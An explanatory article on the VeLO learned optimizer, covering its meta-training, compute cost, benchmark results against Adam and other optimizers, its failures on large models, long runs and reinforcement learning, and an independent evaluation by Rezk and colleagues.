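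The networks were small. A fully connected image classifier, for example, had up to four hidden layers of 8 to 128 units and took images between 4 and 32 pixels wide. For many families, the program also chose among eleven activation functions, including rarely used ones such as sine and cosine. The 2016 optimizer had failed after a change of activation function, so varying it across tasks was an obvious precaution.

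Some of the generated tasks took 10,000 times as long per step as others, and the slow ones would have used up most of the compute. Compiling a task could take minutes, so timing every candidate was impractical. Instead, the team timed about 10,000 random tasks and trained networks to predict the time from a task's description. The program then mostly drew tasks with a predicted time of at most 20 microseconds per step. At that limit it used only image models. It included language models only when the limit was 100 microseconds or more, so VeLO was probably trained on them much less, although later phases of meta-training moved towards larger tasks.

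The program also altered many tasks to change how they trained, a step the team called task augmentation. It cut the batch size in 20% of tasks and lowered the numerical precision in another random 20%. In 5% of tasks, it delayed each gradient by one to eight steps, as can happen when many machines train a model without waiting for one another. Other alterations rescaled the gradients or replaced them with noisier estimates.

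The most common alteration, which the program made in five out of seven tasks, was to rescale the weights. Instead of storing a weight $w$, the program stores $u = w/\tau$ and multiplies it by $\tau$ whenever the network uses it. The network's initial outputs stay the same, but training changes. Adam moves $u$ by about $\eta$ per step regardless of the gradient's size, so it moves $w$ by about $\tau\eta$. With $\eta = 0.001$, that is about 0.1 if $\tau = 100$ and 0.00001 if $\tau = 0.01$, so no fixed step size suits both.

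Lv and colleagues had used the same idea over a much narrower range. VeLO's scaling factors ranged from 0.001 to 1,000 at their widest, and could apply to the whole model, to each tensor separately or to each weight. VeLO's step is multiplied by $\lVert p\rVert$, which helps because dividing a whole tensor by $\tau$ also divides its norm by $\tau$. If the networks' outputs stay the same, $w$ therefore moves by the same amount for any $\tau$. In *Celo*'s later experiments, rescaling improved transfer for all five learned-optimizer designs compared, including a smaller version of VeLO.

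### Four phases of meta-training

The team estimated gradients with ordinary ES on complete runs. The two runs in each pair started from the same weights and used the same batches of data, so most of the difference between their scores came from the change in $\theta$. Each run's score was its final training loss, measured on additional batches. PES would have allowed more frequent updates, but complete runs were simpler, needed less communication between machines and made it easy to target the final loss.

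When thousands of different tasks are combined, those with large losses can dominate the average gradient. A task with losses in the hundreds, for example, would outweigh one with losses near 2. Metz and colleagues therefore rescaled each task's gradient to length one before averaging, which gave every task equal weight. They acknowledged that the procedure then no longer minimizes a well-defined meta-loss, and that noise can make it step in a direction that worsens performance. It still worked better than rescaling the losses by hand.

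Full-length runs on large tasks would have been too slow at the beginning, so the team started with small tasks and short runs. They changed the settings by hand as problems appeared:

1. The first phase used the smallest tasks and lasted about 17 days. Each update of $\theta$ averaged gradients from 131,072 tasks.
2. When VeLO began to overfit to these tasks, the team moved to medium-sized ones and reduced the number per update to 40,960.
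3. VeLO then started to diverge on some evaluation tasks. The team returned to an earlier checkpoint and doubled the number of tasks per update to 81,920.
4. Performance on long runs was still poor, so they raised the maximum horizon from 20,000 steps to 200,000 and added larger tasks. This slowed meta-training considerably but greatly improved long runs.

The team described the process as ad hoc and hard to replicate. They had the resources for only one full-scale run, so nobody knows how much a second VeLO would have differed from the first.

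### Ten times GPT-3?

Meta-training ran on 1,000 to 4,000 TPU chips for about four weeks. Metz and colleagues put the total at about 4,000 TPU-months, which is close to the maximum for those figures because it equals 4,000 chips running for a full month. Most of the chips were designed for running trained models and would otherwise have sat idle in Google data centers around the world. They suited the work because each could train its own tasks and send back only a gradient for $\theta$, which needs little network capacity.

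In 2026, Moudgil and colleagues put the cost at about ten times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They did not show a calculation, but a simple one gives nearly the same answer. A TPU v4 chip can perform at most about $2.75\times10^{14}$ operations per second, and a month has about $2.6\times10^6$ seconds:

$$4{,}000 \times 2.6\times10^{6} \times 2.75\times10^{14} \approx 2.9\times10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

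Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

$$6 \times 1.75\times10^{11} \times 3\times10^{11} \approx 3.2\times10^{23}\ \text{operations}$$

The ratio is about nine, but the first figure assumes every chip was a TPU v4 running at peak speed for the whole month. VeLO's chips came from three generations, and the older ones were slower. The tasks were also too small to use the chips fully. The team reported less than 10% use of the matrix units, which provide nearly all of a TPU's peak speed. At 10% use, VeLO's meta-training would have taken about as much arithmetic as training GPT-3.

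Chip time is a fairer measure of cost, because an underused chip still costs money. At 40% of peak speed, a good rate for a large language model, training GPT-3 would take about 1,100 months of TPU v4 time. Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, between three and four times as much, though mostly on cheaper chips.

### Results on small models

The main test was VeLOdrome, a set of 83 tasks that each take less than an hour on one chip. The tasks resembled those used in meta-training but had more conventional designs. VeLO trained each network for 10,000 steps. The team then ran Adam with a range of learning rates for up to 300,000 steps and found how many steps the best run took to match VeLO's final training loss. The largest speedup they could measure was therefore a factor of 30.

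VeLO was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks. It was more than 4 times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. Metz and colleagues also tried 1,000 hyperparameter settings per task for NAdamW, a version of AdamW with Nesterov momentum. A single VeLO run beat the best of these on more than 85% of the tasks.

The speedups over Adam look larger than they should because Adam's learning rate stayed constant. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of a run usually reduces the final loss, and VeLO had learned to do something similar. An appendix therefore repeats the comparison with stronger baselines, adding RAdam (a variant of Adam) and Adam with two learning-rate schedules. Neither schedule fit the length of the run. One had only halved the learning rate after 10,000 steps, by which point a standard cosine schedule would have brought it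 to about zero. The comparison with NAdamW is the most informative because the search over its settings included cosine schedules.

The appendix tables also give much lower medians than the main result suggests. The tables aren't labelled with the tasks they cover, but they almost certainly cover a larger set of 109, which adds other image models, 3D scene reconstruction, training with ES gradients and the training of learned optimizers. They can't cover just the 83 tasks, because VeLO's speedup was above 1 on every one of those, and its fifth percentile in the tables is 0.03.

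The table below shows some of these results. OptList is a fixed list of NAdamW settings to try in order, and Shampoo is a family of hand-designed optimizers that rescale whole matrices of gradients. "5th percentile" is the speedup that an optimizer exceeded on 95% of tasks.

| Optimizer and runs per task | Median speedup over Adam | Mean speedup over Adam | 5th percentile over Adam | Median speedup over stronger baselines |
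|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO, 1 run | 3.25 | 7.10 | 0.03 | 2.18 |
| The team's 2020 learned optimizer, 1 run | 0.96 | 3.39 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| OptList, best of 10 | 1.60 | 3.76 | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| Shampoo, best of 90 | 3.01 | 6.60 | 0.85 | 1.61 |
| NAdamW, best of 1,000 | 2.70 | 7.74 | 1.47 | 1.75 |

VeLO was the best choice for someone with time for only a few runs. One VeLO run typically did much better than the best of ten runs from OptList. It also did much better than the 2020 optimizer, although that optimizer was at a slight disadvantage because the team had meta-trained it to reduce validation loss. The result was closer against a very thorough search with NAdamW, which had a higher mean than VeLO but a lower median.

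VeLO was less reliable than the tuned optimizers, however. On about one task in twenty, Adam needed 300 steps or fewer to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000, which is a speedup of 0.03 or less for VeLO. It performed worst with ES gradients and when training learned optimizers.

VeLOdrome was also not an entirely independent test. Throughout meta-training, the team checked VeLO on a subset of the VeLOdrome tasks and used the results to decide when to change the settings. That could have favored VeLO slightly, even though it was never meta-trained on those exact tasks.

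### Results on larger models

The team next tested VeLO on six larger workloads from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium. As a realistic baseline, they ran Adam with warmup, a cosine schedule and 20 random combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They ran VeLO once on each workload.

On training loss, VeLO beat all 20 Adam runs on a vision transformer, a translation model and the speech recognizer DeepSpeech. It roughly matched the best Adam run on the image classifier ResNet-50 and on Conformer, another speech recognizer. On a graph network that predicts molecular properties, it finished near the middle of the Adam runs. Validation results were similar for most workloads, but on ResNet-50 VeLO overfitted and did much worse than Adam.

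When the team gave Adam 100 tuning runs per workload and also searched over its two averaging constants and the warmup length, Adam overtook VeLO on one workload, translation. Rezk and colleagues later tested VeLO independently on four MLCommons workloads and found no consistent advantage.

VeLO matched tuned Adam on a 200-million-parameter transformer that played 46 Atari games, and matched the related optimizer Adafactor on a 300-million-parameter language model. On the smaller of the large vision transformers, it equaled or beat an Adam recipe that researchers had refined by hand for more than a year. On a graph network that predicts crystal energies, 46,000 steps with VeLO gave a lower training loss than 184,000 steps with tuned Adam, but predictions for unseen crystals were worse until the team limited the size of the gradients. VeLO performed worse on models above about 500 million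 parameters and on runs approaching 200,000 steps.

### Large batches and a learned schedule

Larger batches let more chips work on each step, so a run needs fewer steps and can finish sooner. Beyond the critical batch size, the benefit shrinks and the final loss gets worse for the same amount of data. Metz and colleagues measured this on two five-layer transformers, using 524,288 training examples in every run, so a run at the largest batch size, 65,536, had only eight steps. VeLO could use batches about ten times as large as tuned Adam could before its loss got worse.

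VeLO's advantage with large batches held partly on the MLCommons workloads. With batches eight times the usual size, VeLO beat Adam on all workloads except the graph network. At 32 times the usual size, both optimizers did poorly, and each beat the other on three workloads. On a language model with 100 million parameters, VeLO showed no clear gain in usable batch size.

The team also recorded the average size of VeLO's steps in each tensor. The steps grew quickly at the start, shrank, then grew slowly until near the end, when they shrank again. The first increase and final decrease resemble a warmup and decay, which nobody had programmed into VeLO. The slow growth in between was new to the team. Step sizes differed by up to six orders of magnitude between tensors of the same model, far more than with Adam or SGD. VeLO also took smaller steps in larger transformers, as people do when they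 set learning rates by hand.

Because VeLO optimizes the final loss and receives the planned length of the run, much of the improvement often comes late. On two small image networks, with runs of between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the loss fell sharply just before the end each time. Someone who stopped such a run early would get a much worse model than someone who finished it.

Another experiment tested whether VeLO used its loss inputs. The team trained an image classifier that tends to overfit, and gave VeLO the validation loss instead of the training loss. Once the validation loss stopped improving, VeLO took smaller steps and the network overfitted less. Meta-training had used only training loss, so VeLO had apparently learned a general response to a loss that stops falling.

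The team improved VeLO further for a small transformer. Five more days of meta-training on 16 chips raised its speedup over Adam on that model from 3.2 to 4.2 times. This version was also about 10% faster on a transformer four times as wide, so people might be able to specialize VeLO on a small model before using it on a larger one.

### The forecast

Metz and colleagues concluded that, with enough compute and data, learned optimizers can outperform the best hand-designed ones, as learned algorithms have elsewhere in machine learning. They estimated that learning an optimizer takes about 100 million times as much compute as most supervised learning tasks, but expected this requirement to fall steeply. Their precedent was neural architecture search, in which programs look for better network designs. Early searches needed hundreds of chips, but later methods reduced the compute required by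 several orders of magnitude.

The VeLO team also predicted that, as compute and data grow, meta-learned algorithms will replace the loss functions that people still design by hand, along with their choices about the order in which models see training data and how to adapt a trained model to a new task.

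## Where VeLO failed on larger models, longer runs and continued training

The VeLO paper is also the main source on the optimizer's failures. Metz and colleagues counted any result clearly worse than a tuned baseline as a failure, which is a strict standard for an optimizer that ran without tuning. VeLO failed on larger models, on longer runs, when continuing an earlier run, and in reinforcement learning. The team's general explanation was that all these tasks were very unlike the ones in meta-training. That is surely right, but it doesn't identify which of the many differences caused the failures, and only some of the team's experiments can determine that.

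### Larger models

The vision transformers gave the cleanest test of how model size affects VeLO's performance. The team trained several versions on 900 million examples from JFT-3B, a Google collection of about three billion photographs. No photograph was repeated, so overfitting had little effect. VeLO matched or beat the hand-refined Adam recipe on every ViT-B model, but began to fall behind on ViT-L (about 300 million parameters) and did notably worse on ViT-H (about 650 million). The larger versions are both wider and deeper, so the comparison can't separate the effects of width and depth.

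In another experiment, the team varied only the width of three kinds of network, training each for 10,000 steps and retuning Adam's learning rate at each width. On a five-layer transformer, VeLO kept a steady lead over Adam from a width of 16 up to 16,384, and a 10-million-parameter model trained by VeLO ended with a lower loss than a 100-million-parameter model trained by Adam. On an autoencoder and an image classifier, VeLO led while the networks were narrow, but Adam caught up or overtook it as they widened. *µLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes width beyond the meta-training range as a particular weakness of learned optimizers. Metz and colleagues suspected the same cause for VeLO's failures, since few of its meta-training tasks had as many as 25 million parameters.

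When the team used VeLO to train a transformer language model with 100 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of C4, a public collection of web text, many of the runs diverged. They traced the divergence to the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, which kept growing until the computer's number format could no longer hold them accurately. A small penalty on the squared weights, with a coefficient of $10^{-6}$, made training stable. Unlike AdamW's decay, this penalty was part of the loss, so it affected VeLO only through the gradients. It also gave VeLO a hyperparameter to tune, although VeLO was supposed to need none. With the penalty, VeLO beat Adafactor with a tuned learning rate at small batch sizes but lost to it at very large ones.

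The success of the penalty supports the team's diagnosis, but why the weights grew is less certain. The team thought the size of the models was the likely reason. VeLO's update formula suggests a possible mechanism, which they did not test. Each step is proportional to $\lVert p\rVert$, the length of the tensor's weight vector. Suppose every step is 1% as long as that vector and at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, each step then multiplies the length by $\sqrt{1+0.01^2}\approx 1.00005$:

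- After 2,000 steps, the median run length for most of meta-training, the weights have grown by about 10%.
- After 20,000 steps, they are 2.7 times as long.
- After 200,000 steps, they are about 22,000 times as long.

If the steps had constant length, the weights would grow only as the square root of the number of steps. VeLO's networks could prevent the runaway growth by outputting smaller steps. But a 10% increase does little harm to the final loss of a short run, so meta-training would have done little to teach them this.

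The largest test was a single training run of an 8-billion-parameter transformer on 160 billion tokens, with the weight penalty included from the start. The baseline was Adafactor with an untuned learning rate and a quarter of VeLO's batch size. VeLO was unstable and had a higher loss than Adafactor at the same step, despite having trained on four times as much text. Moudgil and colleagues later reported that VeLO also failed to generalize to a 1.3-billion-parameter language model.

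VeLO also had to update each layer independently in the 8-billion-parameter run, because the training software handled the layers with a single repeated routine to save compilation time. VeLO normally combines information from all tensors, but here the layers shared only the overall loss. The same restriction applied to the 300-million-parameter language model on which VeLO matched tuned Adafactor, so it does not always ruin training, though it might matter more in a model with 32 layers than in one with 16. A single run with this many differences from meta-training can't establish why VeLO failed.

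The extra arithmetic in each VeLO step does not explain these results, because the team compared losses after equal numbers of steps. It might also add little time at scale. For PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters spread over 3,072 chips, the team estimated that VeLO would add about 2% to the time per step. In practice, the overhead ranged from negligible to twice the training time, mostly because some software stored every parameter on every chip and repeated the optimizer's work on each.

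### Longer runs

The team trained five small networks for up to 100,000 steps using a version of VeLO from before the last phase of meta-training, when runs were still capped at 20,000 steps. It worked well on some networks, but on others the loss rose and fell unpredictably.

They tried two remedies, gradient accumulation and more meta-training. Gradient accumulation combines the gradients from several batches into one update. With ten batches per update, a run of 100,000 batches needs only 10,000 updates, well within VeLO's range. The additional meta-training used runs of up to 200,000 steps. It removed the instability on one image classifier and greatly improved the results on two transformers. Because VeLO's architecture stayed the same, this is good evidence that the limited range of run lengths had caused the problem.

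Very long runs remained rare even in the last phase. The program drew run lengths from a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to 200–2,000, 2,000–20,000 and 20,000–200,000 steps, so only about 4% of runs would have exceeded 150,000 steps. Slow runs also risked being wasted, because $\theta$ had often changed by the time they finished and the program discarded gradients more than about ten updates out of date. The team did not know how much this delay affected the final optimizer.

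On the graph network for crystal energies, VeLO was far more effective than Adam for runs of up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than Adam and worse than it had in shorter runs. Adam was not an especially strong baseline, because its learning rate was tuned but held constant throughout.

The team therefore released a version of VeLO with what they called guard rails. If the user declares a run of more than 150,000 steps, the software accumulates gradients to keep the number of updates below that limit. The user can also switch on the weight penalty. The team had similarly reduced the number of updates when training a small image network to imitate a larger one, by raising the batch size to about 65,000 for the longest runs. VeLO beat the published baseline there at every run length.

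Accumulating gradients amounts to using a larger batch, so it works only if VeLO can make good use of larger batches. VeLO could do so on small networks, but it lost to Adafactor at large batch sizes on the language model with 100 million parameters.

### How small errors build up

An update rule can appear stable for thousands of steps and still fail in a longer run. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022) analyzed this on a quadratic loss, the simplest case, in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*. They replaced the learned rule with a matrix that multiplies the gradient by $p$ along a direction with curvature $h$. Each step then multiplies the distance from the minimum along that direction by $1-ph$, as in SGD with learning rate $p$.

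Unlike a learning rate, $p$ can turn out slightly negative, and the rule then moves uphill in that direction. If $ph = -0.0001$, the distance grows by 22% over 2,000 steps and about 500-million-fold over 200,000 steps. Progress in other directions can easily hide the 22% growth, so a score based on short runs barely reflects the flaw.

Harrison and colleagues' main remedy was to add an ordinary descent step, of size $\alpha$, to the learned one. The factor becomes $1-(\alpha+p)h$, and training is stable as long as

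$$-\alpha < p < \frac{2}{h} - \alpha$$

The learned rule can now be wrong by up to $\alpha$ in the uphill direction without causing divergence. But the upper limit is lower, so the learned part has to stay small.

They built these ideas into STAR, a modified version of the 197-parameter rule. STAR adds a step based on Adam and momentum, divides the learned step by the typical size of the gradient, and uses strong weight decay on the optimizer's own parameters during meta-training. They meta-trained STAR and the original rule for 2,000 steps on the same small tasks. The original diverged on longer runs, while STAR remained stable for almost a hundred times as many steps. After meta-training on a single image classifier, STAR also kept lowering the loss on four unfamiliar tasks when they chose the weight decay well, whereas the original rule diverged on all four. The two optimizers were otherwise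 identical, so a rule's design can cause failures on long runs even when the meta-training is the same.

VeLO has no such ordinary descent step, and it sets its step size by multiplying its networks' raw output by the weight norm. Moudgil and colleagues later tested a different learned rule on a language model with 30 million parameters, and found that rescaling each step to a standard size, instead of using the raw output, lowered the validation loss from 3.96 to 3.81. But a stable optimizer is not necessarily a fast one. On the VeLO team's set of 109 tasks, STAR's median speedup over tuned Adam was 0.5, compared with 3.25 for VeLO, although STAR had been trained on only one task.

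Errors can also accumulate without any unstable direction. Huang and colleagues write the gap between the actual weights and the ideal ones after $m$ steps as

$$w_m - w_m^* \approx \sum_{n=0}^{m-1} C_{n,m}\,\epsilon_n$$

Here $\epsilon_n$ is the error in the update at step $n$, and $C_{n,m}$ is how much that error has grown or shrunk by step $m$. If $C_{n,m}$ is 1 and the errors all point the same way, a run ten times as long ends ten times as far from the ideal. Later steps so start from weights less like those the learned rule was trained on, where it is likely to make larger errors.

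Huang and colleagues argue that the usual form of meta-training makes this worse. Because every run starts from random weights, the optimizer keeps training on early steps after it has mastered them and trains too little on later ones. Their argument concerns optimizers that learn from short pieces of a run. VeLO learned from the final loss of complete runs, so the end of each run counted. But very few of those runs reached a 150,000th step, so VeLO had much less training on steps that late than on the first 200, which every run included.

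Neither analysis examined VeLO's own failures. Metz and colleagues estimated that VeLO worked well on 90% to 95% of the tasks they tried, and listed the reasons for its occasional divergence as an open question.

### Continuing a finished run

People often train a model past the planned end to improve it further or adapt it to new data. VeLO is badly suited to this because it needs the total number of steps in advance and its meta-training runs always started from random weights.

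The first problem with continuing a run past its declared length is that VeLO's networks receive inputs they were not trained on. VeLO has nine progress values of the form $\tanh(10(t/T-s))$, and in the last two $s$ is 1.0 and 1.1. In a normal run $t/T$ never exceeds 1, so these two values never rise above 0 and $-0.76$ respectively. If the run continues to one and a half times its declared length, both are almost exactly 1.

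Metz and colleagues compared four ways of continuing training on 620 tasks. Each task had 20,000 steps in total, split between two VeLO runs at a random point, which was halfway through on average.

| Method | VeLO's stored averages and memory | Step count and declared length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive continue | Kept | Count passes the original length | Worst method on 52% of tasks |
| Full reset | Cleared | Count restarts, length of the second run only | Second worst overall |
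| Reset steps | Kept | Count restarts, length of the second run only | Best way to continue on 25% of tasks |
| Increase steps | Kept | Count continues, length raised to the new total | Best way to continue on 49% of tasks |

The naive method tended to diverge slowly. A full reset often caused a large jump in the loss, followed by a slow and partial recovery. Raising the declared length brings the progress inputs back into their normal range, and it worked best, as expected if unfamiliar inputs were the problem. A single uninterrupted run did better than this method on only 54% of tasks. These comparisons rank the methods but do not measure how much their losses differed. The tasks were also no longer than VeLO's early meta-training runs.

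The second problem appeared when VeLO took over from another optimizer. The team trained a small image classifier with Adam for 8,000 steps and then with VeLO for 12,000. The loss jumped immediately after the switch, though it eventually fell below what Adam reached when it continued training. VeLO did better still when it trained the same network from random weights for 12,000 steps, so starting from Adam's weights had made its result worse.

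The team concluded that VeLO has limited ability to start from trained weights. A plausible reason is that VeLO learned to increase the step size rapidly at the beginning of a run. Large steps suit random weights, which contain nothing worth preserving, but they can destroy what a trained network has learned. The team based its conclusion on a single small network and did not test the most common case, fine-tuning a large model on new data.

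### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent and learns from rewards. The team used two training methods to compare VeLO with Adam on Ant, a standard task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk as far as possible to the right. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), the robot trained with VeLO learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than the one trained with Adam at default settings. With gradients from evolution strategies, the robot trained with VeLO only learned to stand still. Changing the run length declared to VeLO did not solve either problem.

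The largest network had five layers of 256 units, so size can't explain the failure. Noisy gradients alone don't obviously explain it either, since about 8% of VeLO's meta-training tasks used gradients from evolution strategies. However, VeLO also did poorly with such gradients on ordinary tasks. Moudgil and colleagues confirmed the weakness on Atari games with PPO, where VeLO's reward stopped improving far below that of tuned AdamW. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the Ant result as evidence that designing learned optimizers for such tasks is still unsolved.

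The most likely cause is that the problem changes during training. As *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) explains, a PPO agent collects its own data, so the situations it encounters change as its behavior improves. The values its second network has to predict also change. The problem stays fixed within one batch of experience but shifts between batches, which makes averages of past gradients misleading.

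VeLO matched Adam on the multi-game Atari transformer, which learned from a fixed set of recorded games, and this result fits the explanation. VeLO's use of the loss as an input may add to the difficulty. VeLO takes smaller steps when the loss stops falling, and a PPO loss need not fall as the agent improves. The team did not test either idea on Ant.

### Why large language models combine these problems

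Developers usually train a large language model in stages, and each stage takes VeLO outside its meta-training range. Pretraining involves billions of parameters and often a very long run. For example, training on 10 trillion tokens with 16 million tokens per batch takes 625,000 steps. VeLO's guard rails would combine five of these batches into each update, for an effective batch of 80 million tokens.

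Developers may then extend pretraining when more data or computing time becomes available. With a hand-designed optimizer and a warmup-stable-decay schedule, they can decide later when to stop. VeLO must be given the run's length at the first step, and the best way to extend a run requires VeLO's stored averages and memory. People who download a published model normally get only the weights, so they have to use a full reset, the second-worst method in the team's comparison. Fine-tuning adds the difficulty of new data, and reinforcement learning adds that of a problem that keeps changing.

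The obvious solution is to include such tasks in meta-training, but with evolution strategies that would take an enormous amount of compute. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about $1.2\times10^{20}$ operations. Even if every chip had been a TPU v4 running at 40% of peak speed, the 4,000 TPU-months used to train VeLO would have been enough for only about 10,000 such runs. In its second phase, meta-training used about four times that many tasks for a single update of $\theta$, and each task required two runs.

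## The independent test of VeLO and whether its cost was repaid

Most of the evidence so far comes from VeLO's own developers, who chose both the tasks and the baselines. In 2023 Rezk and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested VeLO independently and concluded that it has a hyperparameter that needs tuning, doesn't consistently find better solutions than hand-designed optimizers, and doesn't reduce the training loss faster. They also questioned whether VeLO justified the 4,000 TPU-months used to train it. Their measurements are more favorable to VeLO than these conclusions suggest, because it did well on validation data.

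### Four workloads and five untuned baselines

The team used four workloads from the MLCommons benchmark: ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a graph network that predicts molecular properties (OGBG), a network that predicts ad clicks (Criteo), and a U-Net that reconstructs MRI scans (FastMRI). They wanted workloads as close as possible to VeLO's meta-training tasks.

The baselines were SGD with ordinary momentum, SGD with Nesterov momentum, Adam, NAdam (Adam with Nesterov momentum) and NAdamW. Each used one set of default hyperparameters on all four workloads. The three Adam variants used warmup and cosine decay, but the two SGD variants used neither, which may be why they never reached a target.

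The main protocol measures the time to reach a target. For each workload, the team set the target at the best median performance of any optimizer after 75% of the allowed time. They set separate targets for training and validation performance, then repeated the procedure with a limit on steps instead of time. A second protocol fixes the number of steps or the time and compares how good the resulting models are.

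VeLO requires a run length as input. The team gave it either the number of steps that fit within the time limit or 75% of that number, and called the second setting "VeLO Short".

### The aggregate score

Let $t_{a,w}$ be the median time that optimizer $a$ takes to reach the target on workload $w$, and let $r_{a,w}$ be that time divided by the fastest optimizer's time. The performance profile $\rho_a(\tau)$ is the fraction of the $n$ workloads on which $r_{a,w}$ is at most $\tau$. The score is the average height of the profile between 1 and a cutoff $r_{\max}$:

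$$\rho_a(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\left|\{w: r_{a,w}\le\tau\}\right|, \qquad B_a=\frac{1}{r_{\max}-1}\int_1^{r_{\max}}\rho_a(\tau)\,d\tau$$

An optimizer that is fastest on every workload scores 1. A workload adds nothing to the score if the optimizer misses the target or takes more than $r_{\max}$ times as long as the fastest optimizer. The published scores imply that $r_{\max}$ is about 2.7 for time and 1.5 for steps.

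For example, VeLO reached the validation target fastest on FastMRI, took 1.07 times as long as the fastest optimizer on ImageNet and 1.21 times as long on OGBG, and missed the target on Criteo. With a cutoff of 2.7, its score is $\tfrac14(1+0.96+0.87+0)=0.71$.

| Optimizer | Training targets, by time | Validation targets, by time | Training targets, by steps | Validation targets, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
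| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| VeLO Short | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adam reached every training target fastest. This is a poor result for VeLO, which was meta-trained only to achieve a low training loss. However, both VeLO settings beat all five baselines on time to the validation targets.

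VeLO's score of zero on the training targets, measured in steps, is misleading. VeLO reached two of the four targets, on Criteo and OGBG, but took 1.50 and 1.51 times as many steps as Adam, just beyond the cutoff. With the cutoff used when measuring time, it would have scored about 0.35. The cutoff matters even more for the validation targets, also measured in steps. VeLO was the only optimizer to reach all four, yet it scored below Adam, which reached two. With a cutoff of 2.7, VeLO would have scored about 0.82 and come first.

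### The declared number of steps

The table below gives the median time in minutes to each target. A dash means that the optimizer missed the target.

| Target | Time limit | Adam | NAdamW | VeLO | VeLO Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo, training | 190 | 62 | 104 | – | 101 |
| FastMRI, training | 172 | 97 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, training | 1,363 | 806 | 1,181 | – | – |
| OGBG, training | 248 | 155 | – | 220 | – |
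| Criteo, validation | 190 | 127 | 116 | – | – |
| FastMRI, validation | 172 | – | – | 95 | 99 |
| ImageNet, validation | 1,363 | – | 1,058 | 1,043 | 979 |
| OGBG, validation | 248 | – | – | 146 | 121 |

VeLO reached the OGBG training target only with the full declared length, and the Criteo training target only with the shorter one. On OGBG, mean average precision on the training data ended at 76.6% with the full length and 72.6% with the shorter one, against a target of 75.9%.

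On Criteo, noise could explain why VeLO Short reached the target training loss of about 0.1222 and VeLO did not. VeLO Short ended with a slightly higher average training loss than VeLO, 0.1236 against 0.1232. Its loss must have dipped below the target during the run, and small fluctuations can decide whether that happens.

Rezk and colleagues are right that VeLO isn't free of hyperparameters, since it needs the length of the run. But any optimizer with a cosine schedule needs that too, and usually a learning rate. In their experiments, they set the Adam variants' schedules to 75% of the benchmark's suggested number of steps. VeLO Short is therefore the closer comparison when measuring how quickly each optimizer reaches a target, because at the full-length setting VeLO doesn't finish its final decay until the time allowed is nearly over.

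### Was it only early stopping?

Rezk and colleagues suggested that VeLO did well on validation because it trained less effectively. Models overfit on several of the workloads, so fitting the training data less closely can improve results on new data. VeLO's steps also take longer, so it completes fewer in the same time, which has a similar effect to stopping early.

The ImageNet results partly support this explanation. Adam reached 98.6% accuracy on the training photographs and 69.9% on the validation photographs. VeLO reached 97.4% and 72.9%, and VeLO Short 95.7% and 73.2%. But ordinary momentum reached only 94.2% in training and did worst in validation, at 66.2%, so a looser fit to the training photographs can't be enough by itself to improve validation accuracy. The slower step doesn't explain VeLO's lead over Adam either, because the lead was the same when both ran for 150,000 steps.

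In the team's timing runs, a VeLO step took 39% longer than a NAdamW step on Criteo and 18% longer than a momentum step on ImageNet. On FastMRI and OGBG, it took about as long as a Nesterov momentum step.

A more serious objection to VeLO's validation scores is that they depend on very small differences. On FastMRI, four optimizers (Adam, NAdam, NAdamW and VeLO) produced images whose similarity to the true scans was between 72.59% and 72.67%. The target for scoring by time was 72.671%, and only VeLO reached it. The target for scoring by steps was 0.012 percentage points lower, at 72.659%, and Adam reached it first, in 13,344 steps, while VeLO needed 17,649.

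One such result has a large effect on the total because there are only four workloads. Without FastMRI, the validation scores by time would be about 0.67 for VeLO Short, 0.65 for NAdamW and 0.61 for VeLO, so most of the lead would disappear. Each result also comes from only three runs.

The comparison after a fixed number of steps is less sensitive to thresholds, and it supports the team's conclusion that VeLO is not consistently the best optimizer. VeLO had the lowest training loss on OGBG and the lowest validation loss on ImageNet. On Criteo, Adam and NAdamW had lower training and validation losses than VeLO. On FastMRI, the validation losses of VeLO and the Adam variants were practically equal.

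### How baselines and tasks change the ranking

The team also reported an ImageNet run with tuned hyperparameters but did not name the optimizer. It reached 77.5% validation accuracy, more than four points above either VeLO setting. VeLO's 73% had looked good in comparison with untuned baselines. The official target in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* is an error rate of 22.569%, or about 77.4% accuracy, whereas the target in the Edinburgh test was 71.0%.

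Tuning made less difference elsewhere. The tuned runs matched the best default baselines on Criteo and FastMRI. On OGBG, the tuned settings gave the best validation precision, 29.0% compared with 28.3% for VeLO Short, but two of the three runs were unstable.

The VeLO paper reported the opposite ranking on the same network, ResNet-50. Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate and weight decay, and VeLO overfitted and did much worse than Adam on validation data. In the Edinburgh test, Adam had default settings and no weight decay, and VeLO beat it by three points. The ranking could therefore have reversed even if VeLO's behavior changed little between the two tests.

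The choice of workloads probably mattered too. Only ResNet-50 and the OGBG network appear in both tests, so the Edinburgh results can't contradict the original results on any other workload. The Edinburgh test left out the vision transformer, the translation model and DeepSpeech, the three workloads on which VeLO had beaten all 20 Adam runs in the original comparison of training loss. Rezk and colleagues chose their workloads for similarity to VeLO's meta-training, and there is no sign that they picked ones where VeLO would do badly.

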